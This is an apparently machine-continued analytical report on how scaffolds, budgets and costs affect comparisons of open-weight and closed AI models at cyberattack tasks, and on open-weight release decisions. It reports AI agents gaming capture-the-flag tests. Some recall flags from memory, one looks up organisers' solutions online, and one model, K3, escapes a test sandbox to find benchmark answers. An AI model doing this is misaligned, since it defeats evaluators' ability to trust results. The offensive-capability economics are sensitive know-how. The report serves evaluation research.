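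Mythos Preview's coverage is already 91.1%, so the new scaffold could raise it by at most 8.9 points. Assuming the scaffold would not make it worse, its lead over MiMo would shrink from 58.7 points to between 24.1 and 33.0. That would close 44% to 59% of the gap, so MiMo did get closer on these tasks. However, the choice of tasks skews the comparison. They are the easier ones, on which Mythos Preview had already achieved full code execution, so it was almost certain to score high and has little room to improve. On harder tasks, it might gain much more from 2,000 turns.

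An evaluator can avoid all this by giving both models the same scaffold and budget. Two experiments described earlier did so, using scaffolds that the model developers didn't build. In David and Gervais's test, Kimi K2 did about as well as GPT-5.2. In the CTFExplorer test, DeepSeek V4-Pro also did about as well as GPT-5.2, but Gemini 3 Pro beat both. These results are better evidence of near-parity than the 132% figure, but only for short tasks. They also can't be generalized to other scaffolds, because how much a scaffold helps depends on the model.

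### What the same money buys

Attackers pay by the token, so 2,000 turns with a cheap model can cost less than 300 with an expensive one. MiMo's longer run with the new scaffold cost $14.56, which was less than a GPT-5.5 run with coaching messages (about $51) but more than a GPT-5.5 run in Codex (about $10).

AISI's prices for a range run are fairer to compare because every model had the same token budget. The table shows them next to the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

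| Closed and open-weight model | Range run | Per reliably solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

At developers' advertised prices, an attacker could buy almost two runs with GLM-5.2 or 71 with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The task prices also cover only tasks that were easy for both models, so they don't include the cost of repeated failures on hard ones.

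Whether many cheap attempts can replace one good one depends on how often the cheap model succeeds. If the closed model succeeds with probability q, and the same money buys k attempts with an open model that succeeds with probability p each time, the open model does at least as well when

p ≥ 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k).

With AISI's prices for a range run, the required success rates are roughly as follows:

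| Success rate of one Opus run | GLM-5.2 needs per run | V4-Pro needs per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 31% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 71% | 3.2% |

GLM-5.2's lower price helps a little, but the model still has to succeed fairly often to be worth using. V4-Pro could be worth using even with a very low chance of success, provided that chance isn't zero. AISI reported no completed attack by V4-Pro on The Last Ones, but ten runs are far too few to distinguish a 1% chance from none.

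As with any repeated attempts, the attacker also needs a clean copy of the target and a way to tell which attempt worked. Success is harder to confirm when the agent produces a list of possible flaws than when it captures a flag.

A model with a lower price per token can cost as much per result if it uses more tokens. Security engineer Niels Provos describes an example from his open-source framework, IronCurtain, in an article republished by APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific internet registry. IronCurtain keeps a journal on disk, so each agent can start with an empty context and read what the others have found. With Anthropic's models, one investigation of a medium-sized codebase used about 10 million tokens and cost $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus. Five runs with Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens because the model needed more rounds to reach the same conclusion, which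 brought its cost to about the same as Sonnet's.

GLM 5.1 did, however, find a previously unreported flaw that had been in a widely used software library for eighteen years. Provos had changed only the model, not the scaffold. He then used Opus 4.7 to assess the flaw's severity because he considered it the stronger model for deep analysis. A smaller Qwen model couldn't run the workflow at all. Provos has an interest in his framework looking good, but he also concludes that model quality sets a floor on what a scaffold can extract.

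### Did small open models find what Mythos found?

The argument over scaffolds and models became public in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. As evidence of the model's ability, Anthropic described flaws it had found, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both open-source operating systems. Within days, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, replied that small open models could recover much of the same analysis. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws using whatever models suit the job, and its slogan in the dispute was that the advantage lies in the system, not the model.

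In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, along with some context. All eight spotted the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. For the harder OpenBSD flaw, only gpt-oss-120b recovered the full explanation, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it.

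The models in Fort's test had no tools, received only the relevant code and often got a hint about what to look for. Fort therefore called their results an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

A follow-up test weakened the result further. After a reader's challenge, Fort ran each model three times on the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b reported a flaw every time, although it had been fixed. A model that reports a flaw in both versions hasn't shown that it can tell them apart, so its success on the original is weak evidence that it can detect the flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b was right about both versions in every run.

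Fort had selected the relevant code by hand, so the security company Semgrep tested whether models could find the flaws without that help. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models the whole file and a simple request to find the vulnerability, eight times each. Three were leading closed models and two were open-source by Semgrep's classification. None found either flaw completely. Semgrep argues that selecting the right function is the hard part, much as finding a proof is harder than checking one.

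The objection is sound, but it applies to closed models as much as to open ones. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file attempts. When Semgrep narrowed the search to the right function, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus did about equally well on that flaw, and Qwen came close to Opus on the FreeBSD one. The experiment shows that finding the right function is harder than recognising the flaw in it. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, so the experiment doesn't show whether that model is better at searching or just had a better scaffold.

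Another company, Vidoc Security, found evidence that the scaffold helps. It ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in opencode, an open-source coding agent, with a workflow that reviews code in chunks. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. Both models reproduced the FreeBSD finding every time, but only partly reproduced two other showcase flaws. Opus 4.6 did much better with Vidoc's workflow than with Semgrep's simple prompt, though the two companies may also have graded the answers differently.

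### Searching everything cheaply

AISLE responded to Semgrep's objection by no longer choosing which function the model examines. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a small model. The model writes a short security briefing on the file, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings in several rounds. It can search the code for text but can't run anything.

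Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and did not flag the repaired version in any of them. The smaller gpt-oss-20b found it twice and Qwen3-32B once. These results are much stronger evidence than the first test, because the scanner had to pick out one function from 1,653 lines of code. But the scanner's prompts include worked examples of common kinds of memory error, and the FreeBSD flaw is one of those kinds. Fort doesn't report that the scanner found the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and expects it to miss most of AISLE's own more complex discoveries.

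Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap but closed model, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. The scan produced hundreds of candidate flaws, and Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. Open-weight models later detected the 26-year-old error too, when Fort pointed them at the right file. Computing for the whole project cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent on review.

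Reviewing the results of this approach takes a lot of work. A scanner that wrongly flags just 1% of 35,000 clean files produces 350 false alarms, and reviewers can easily miss a handful of real flaws among them.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. Neither model reported that flaw on the first run. Gemma 4 31B reported 30 flaws, but only one was real, and it wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw but rejected it during review.

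In repeat runs, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 scans of the file, and gpt-oss-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 reviews, so the models' first misses were at least partly bad luck. But the repeats concentrated on a file that clearbluejar already knew was vulnerable. Someone looking for unknown flaws would have to repeat the scan on every file and would get more false alarms with each repeat.

The researcher, clearbluejar, then added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to 4, and it kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five tries. The experiment cost about $12. The scaffold clearly improved an open model's results without any change to the model, although clearbluejar also sells a course on building such systems.

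### Does the system matter more than the model?

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a test of models with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. The models recovered all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a program when they ran inside a hand-built pipeline. When they worked autonomously, they produced no confirmed crashes for the nine flaws and pointed to the right line of code for two. The paper concludes that much of the capability lies in the system.

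That is true of this test, but the pipeline contained a lot of human expertise about where to look and how to check. An attacker who already has that expertise gains a cheap assistant, while one who lacks it gains much less unless someone else publishes the pipeline. Community scaffolds matter because they let people reuse expertise they don't have.

AISLE's record supports a similar reading. Fort reports in *“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company's full system found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished scanning the same code, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. Mythos Preview therefore did not find everything. The result isn't evidence about open-weight models, because AISLE uses a mixture of models, including Anthropic's. It also doesn't show which system is better, since a second search of a large codebase often finds something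 the first one missed.

The best evidence that the gap comes from the model rather than the scaffold is in exploit building. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts at turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic reported these figures itself and has reason to stress how capable its restricted model is. But such a large difference between two models in one experiment is hard to attribute to the scaffold, and it fits the independent ExploitBench results, where Mythos Preview is also far ahead.

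Fort accepts much of this. He thinks finding flaws is already widely accessible, but exploiting them may depend more on frontier models. None of the small models he tried came up with the key step in Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit, although some proposed other approaches that he didn't test. He argues that defenders rarely need a full exploit. That is a fair point about AISLE's customers, but it doesn't address what attackers can do.

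The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A scaffold can search everywhere instead of relying on the model's judgement about where to look, and it can filter out false alarms with extra checks. It is less able to supply an idea that the model lacks. Scaffolding still helps with exploits, as MiMo's gains show, but Mythos Preview got much further with a much lower turn limit.

### Open-weight agents in real attacks

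By late 2026, attackers were using these tools in real attacks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving hacking frameworks originally designed for authorised testing. The NCSC said one of these, Artex, was drawing the most attention. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because such frameworks were widely available and could be combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

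Three weeks earlier, officials in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) described a surge in the number of vulnerabilities that software companies were finding and fixing, but said that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The later statement is compatible with this because it concerns attacks on familiar weaknesses. The NCSC stressed that none of them were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability.

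This is good evidence that community scaffolds and cheap models are useful to criminals, but poor evidence about how open-weight models compare with closed ones. The NCSC mentions open models and illegal resellers together, and a reseller may be supplying a closed model, so the rise can't be credited to open weights alone. Investigators also mainly see attacks that somebody noticed. Nobody can calculate a success rate from the number of incidents without also knowing how many attempts failed and how often a person stepped in to help.

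The choice of targets also hides any difference in skill. An attacker who goes after organisations that have neglected basic security will sensibly pick the cheapest model that is good enough. Even if a closed model could break into far better-defended networks, such attacks would be unlikely to reveal it. The absence of new weaknesses also doesn't prove that open-weight agents can't find them, since GLM 5.1 had already found an eighteen-year-old flaw for Provos by August.

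## How should tests of rival open-weight models take scaffolding into account?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much the release would add to what attackers can already do with open-weight models. A tie with those models on a headline benchmark is not enough to settle this. The developer has to compare the new model with its public rivals on long attacks, give each model the best scaffold it can find, and allow for the scaffolds that outsiders will build later.

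### Does holding back one model achieve anything?

The argument against withholding a model is that if a comparable one is already public, attackers will use that instead, so withholding protects nobody. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, comes close to this view. It interprets a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI hacking skills from malicious users, and it agrees because free open-weight models are now very useful for attacks. Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

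Developers have judged releases partly by what they would add to existing open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 partly because even a version it had trained for misuse didn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do, according to Wallace and colleagues. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company mainly assessed whether its Inkling models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company considers a finding of no material added risk important but not sufficient.

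The premise is easier to examine as a formula. Let N(t) be the highest success rate an attacker can reach with the new model at time t, using the best scaffold that exists by then, and let E(t) be the highest rate with any model that was already public. The release then adds

Δ(t) = max(0, N(t) − E(t)).

The argument holds only if Δ is close to zero for serious attacks and stays there. A headline benchmark usually measures only the difference on short tasks, with one scaffold, around the release date. Lawfare's example has this weakness, since it cites an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive on "structured cyber security tasks". GLM-5.2 was also close to three closed models on Irregular's short tasks, but it completed none of the multi-stage attacks.

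Scaffolds developed after release can improve the rival as well as the new model, so better scaffolds alone don't show that the release adds risk. Suppose the new model and its rival each succeed in 40% of attacks on release day. If new scaffolds later raise both to 60%, both are more dangerous, but the release still adds nothing beyond what the rival provides. If they raise the new model to 60% and the rival to only 50%, the release adds 10 percentage points that didn't exist on the day of the test. Uneven gains are plausible. On SWE-Test, V4-Pro beat GLM-5.2 with one scaffold and lost to it with another, although luck could explain the reversal.

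The best reply to the argument is that wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can release a withheld model a few months later but can't recall a released one. Supporters of release can answer that the harm is usually short-lived, because rivals soon catch up.

Kimi K3 gives some support to both sides. CAISI ranked GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. K3 then beat it on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones, so K3's weights did add something. But AISI expected those weights at the end of July, and Z.ai brought out GLM-5.3 only weeks later, in August. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat K3 on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 also did better than any earlier open-weight model on Irregular's multi-stage attacks. If Moonshot had withheld K3, attackers would probably have waited about a month for something better, which would have given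 defenders some useful time to patch flaws.

Tests should compare how much models cost to run as well as how often they succeed. AISI estimates that a long run with V4-Pro costs about a fortieth as much as one with GLM-5.2. Even if two models succeed equally often, one that is so much cheaper lets attackers make many more attempts for the same money.

The argument is also weaker when every developer relies on it. If each may release a model slightly better than the best public one, and five releases in a row each add 4 points to the attackers' success rate, the rate rises by 20 points. One developer can't prevent this, but a rule that binds its rivals might. In October 2026, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the final rules cover open weights, a Chinese developer could no longer assume that its Chinese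 rivals will publish their models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI faced this decision in October 2026 and chose to weaken its model instead of withholding it. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training and promises to release the full weights by 4 November.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that its model got steadily better at exploiting software as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general data it used midway through training and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

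Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run arbitrary code on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for four models. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

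| Model | Score | Tasks solved, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, unfiltered build | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks exactly, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, the model solved two fewer with the filter. If two results changed by chance, both would change in the same direction half the time. An evaluator would need about 200 tasks to detect a difference of this size reliably, or fewer if they compared the two builds task by task.

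Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the filter's effect. If all the tasks were equally hard, these scores would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%, a gap of 12 points instead of 9.5.

The filter's effect, if real, was small compared with the model's overall progress. The unfiltered build beat K3 by 57 points, and the released model beat it by 48.

Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But closed models are the wrong baseline for arguing that comparable weights are already available, because their developers can filter requests and ban users. An open-weight model could be worse than every leading closed model and still give attackers capabilities they didn't have.

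V4.1-Flash is a better baseline because it is also an open model and scored higher than K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro could still help an attacker, who can try both models. On a test of 21 tasks, V4.1-Flash would have failed three, and K3.1 Pro might have solved any of those.

The comparison may not be like-for-like either. According to Maier, for most of the benchmarks in its announcement, Moonshot ran Kimi inside Claude Code and took competitors' scores from leaderboards, company reports and its own runs. If it did something similar here, a one-task difference could easily come from the set-up. The test is also a poor guide to long attacks, because the agent receives the source code and a hint for one program and doesn't have to find its way through a network.

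### Could later training restore the skill?

The most important unknown is whether outsiders can restore what Moonshot removed. There are reasons to expect they can. The released model scored 48 points higher than K3 despite the filter, so much of its skill probably comes from general coding ability, which outsiders can train further without hacking data. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably kept K3's security knowledge. Training on a few hundred recorded hacking runs has raised the scores of smaller open-weight models by about ten points.

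OpenAI gained almost nothing from training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, and few attackers have the hardware to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. But they may not need to train one, since a better scaffold could make up for a loss of 9.5 points.

Moonshot is in the best position to measure the filter's effect, because it has both the filtered and unfiltered builds. It could train copies of the filtered model on increasing amounts of public hacking data and record how much computing it takes to match the unfiltered build. It could also run both builds with several scaffolds on long attacks, where the filter may have reduced the model's performance more or less than it did on single exploits.

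### What do developers' frameworks require?

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum, an industry body, has published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, and lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks set capability thresholds, require tests of whether a model has reached them, and call for more safeguards if it has.

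Meta assesses risk "with maximum elicitation in mind" under the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Version 2, which it announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It tests the model as part of a system, with the "scaffolding and tooling available for the proposed deployment scenario". It typically does this before adding safety measures. This suits open-weight models because users can remove many of those measures.

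It is hard to say which scaffolds count as "available" for an open-weight model, because outsiders can run it in any scaffold, including ones built after its release. If testers use only the scaffolds that exist on release day, they may find the upper limit of the model's capability for that day but not for the following year.

Under Version 2, Meta plans a new report when it re-releases a model with tools or scaffolding that materially increase dangerous capabilities. An outsider's scaffold could have the same effect without a new release by Meta. Meta also promises to update a report when a change in circumstances materially alters its risk assessment, and a much better community scaffold could reasonably count as such a change. The update would warn defenders, but Meta couldn't withdraw open weights it had already released.

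An assessment also needs updating when a model moves from closed to open access. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta justified releasing the model on the grounds that safeguards reduced its remaining risk to "moderate or lower". That reasoning wouldn't hold for open weights if users could remove the safeguards. The question may soon come up for a newer model, Muse Wonder. Meta hadn't said whether it would publish that model's weights when Constantin reported on it in October (*Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026).

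Meta also compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies', and promises to report their test results. This is close to the comparison required for the comparable-weights argument, but the class can include closed models. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss separated open-weight from closed models more clearly. Wallace and colleagues compared their specially trained version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with the closed model o3. Only the comparison with open-weight models bears on what the release would add to the weights attackers already had. The comparison with o3 helped to show how dangerous the model was in absolute terms, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold.

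### Can an agent capture a flag without the skill?

Weak scaffolds and small budgets make scores too low. Scores can also be too high, because an agent can capture a flag without using the skill the puzzle is meant to test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 1,435 attempts by six models, including GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. The 240 puzzles came from four collections, including Cybench and InterCode, and every model ran in the D-CIPHER scaffold.

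For each captured flag, a language model judge looked for the step where the agent first exploited the target. If that step came before the flag appeared, Milner and colleagues credited the agent with an attack. When the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning, human reviewers decided whether the agent had worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
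|---|---|
| Carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| Worked it out by reasoning | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

The last row represents about 171 flags. Of these, 151 were exposed where the agent could read them without an attack, and another 17 involved memory or an outside source. In one run, V4-Pro couldn't download the program it needed, but wrote that the puzzle was well known and produced the right flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target and found the organisers' published solution online. Constantin reports that K3 attracted attention in August for similar behaviour, after it escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers.

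A scaffold can raise an agent's score without making it better at hacking. Milner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which web search nearly doubled an agent's score, from 12.6% to 24.1%, but the agent got several of its flags from public solutions.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. This rule is somewhat harsh, because it also rejects the 115 flags that agents worked out by reasoning, a legitimate way to solve some puzzles. All the models, including V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, lost similar shares of their scores, so the overstatement matters most when a developer compares a score with a fixed danger threshold. It can still change the order of models with similar scores, and the rankings before and after the correction had a correlation of only 0.60.

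The share of captured flags that had no support depended more on the choice of puzzles than on the choice of model. It was 31.0% on Cybench and 8.6% on CTFTiny, a smaller collection. A developer that compares its Cybench score with a rival's score on another collection could be comparing quite different amounts of real hacking.

An unsupported flag doesn't prove that the agent lacked the skill, since an agent has no reason to attack when the flag is in plain view. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of the judge's verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had earned its flag and 86.7% of the verdicts that it had not shown an exploit. The test could also have understated skill because each attempt had a limit of $3, and because an agent that can't reach its target may fail however skilled it is.

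Evaluators have to examine the whole record of a run to catch flags that were not backed by an attack. A simple check on the command that revealed the flag raised an alarm for 28.2% of the flags backed by an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart.

### What should a test report state?

Early research on hacking agents rarely reported enough to support a release decision. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers and found that all of them gave a pass-or-fail success rate but only six analysed the steps within a task. All but two of the papers tested agents on single machines, so they couldn't have shown whether two models were equally good at attacking a network.

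A report should give at least the following details. The examples come from studies described earlier.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | GLM-5.2 solved 10% of SWE-Test with Terminus 2 and 42% with Claude Code |
| Budget | GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon more than tripled with five times as many tokens |
| Stopping rule | MiMo-V2.6-Pro covered 32% of ExploitBench's flags when it could stop early and 53% when it had to continue |
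| Attempts, and how they count | An agent that succeeds 30% of the time scores almost 99% if any of 12 attempts counts |
| How agents achieved their successes | About a sixth of captured flags had no support in the record |

When comparing rivals, evaluators also have to decide whether to use one scaffold for all models or the best one for each. Attackers will choose whatever works best with their model, so using the best scaffold for each is closer to the real threat. On SWE-Test, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both did better in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, so this approach compares them in Claude Code, even though V4-Pro led in Terminus 2. To keep the comparison fair, evaluators should try the same set of scaffolds with each model and put the same effort into each model.

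A developer that works harder to elicit capabilities from its own model than from a rival's can make its release look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wants to publish has a reason to do the opposite, because working harder on the rival, or picking a scaffold that suits it, can make the release look harmless. Its report should therefore also give the time and money it spent on each model. Meta has already promised in its framework to include details of "elicitation, time and resources spent" in its reports.

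The report should also include evidence that more effort no longer helps. Usually this evidence is that success stops rising with more tokens or attempts, but the scaffold can cause that plateau. On ExploitBench, for example, some agents always stopped before the turn limit, so raising it would not have helped them, but making them continue did. Evaluators should therefore change the scaffold as well as the budget before they conclude that a model has reached its limit.

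A margin for later improvement is harder to set. One option is to base it on gains from past scaffolds, measured in odds so that the result can't exceed 100%. The full scaffold that Kang and colleagues built for ExploitBench multiplied DeepSeek-V4-Flash's odds of covering a flag by about three and MiMo's by about four. If a new model succeeds 40% of the time in a test with a plain scaffold, tripling its odds gives a success rate of 67%. So a developer that would withhold a model at 50% should not treat 40% as safely below its limit. A test that already used a strong scaffold would need a smaller margin, but two examples are too few to say how much smaller.

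For the comparable-weights argument, the margin has to cover the difference in how much the two models gain from later scaffolding. Suppose a new model and its public rival both score 40% on release day, and later scaffolds multiply the new model's odds of success by four and the rival's by three. They would then succeed 73% and 67% of the time, so the release would have added about six percentage points, although it seemed to add nothing at first.
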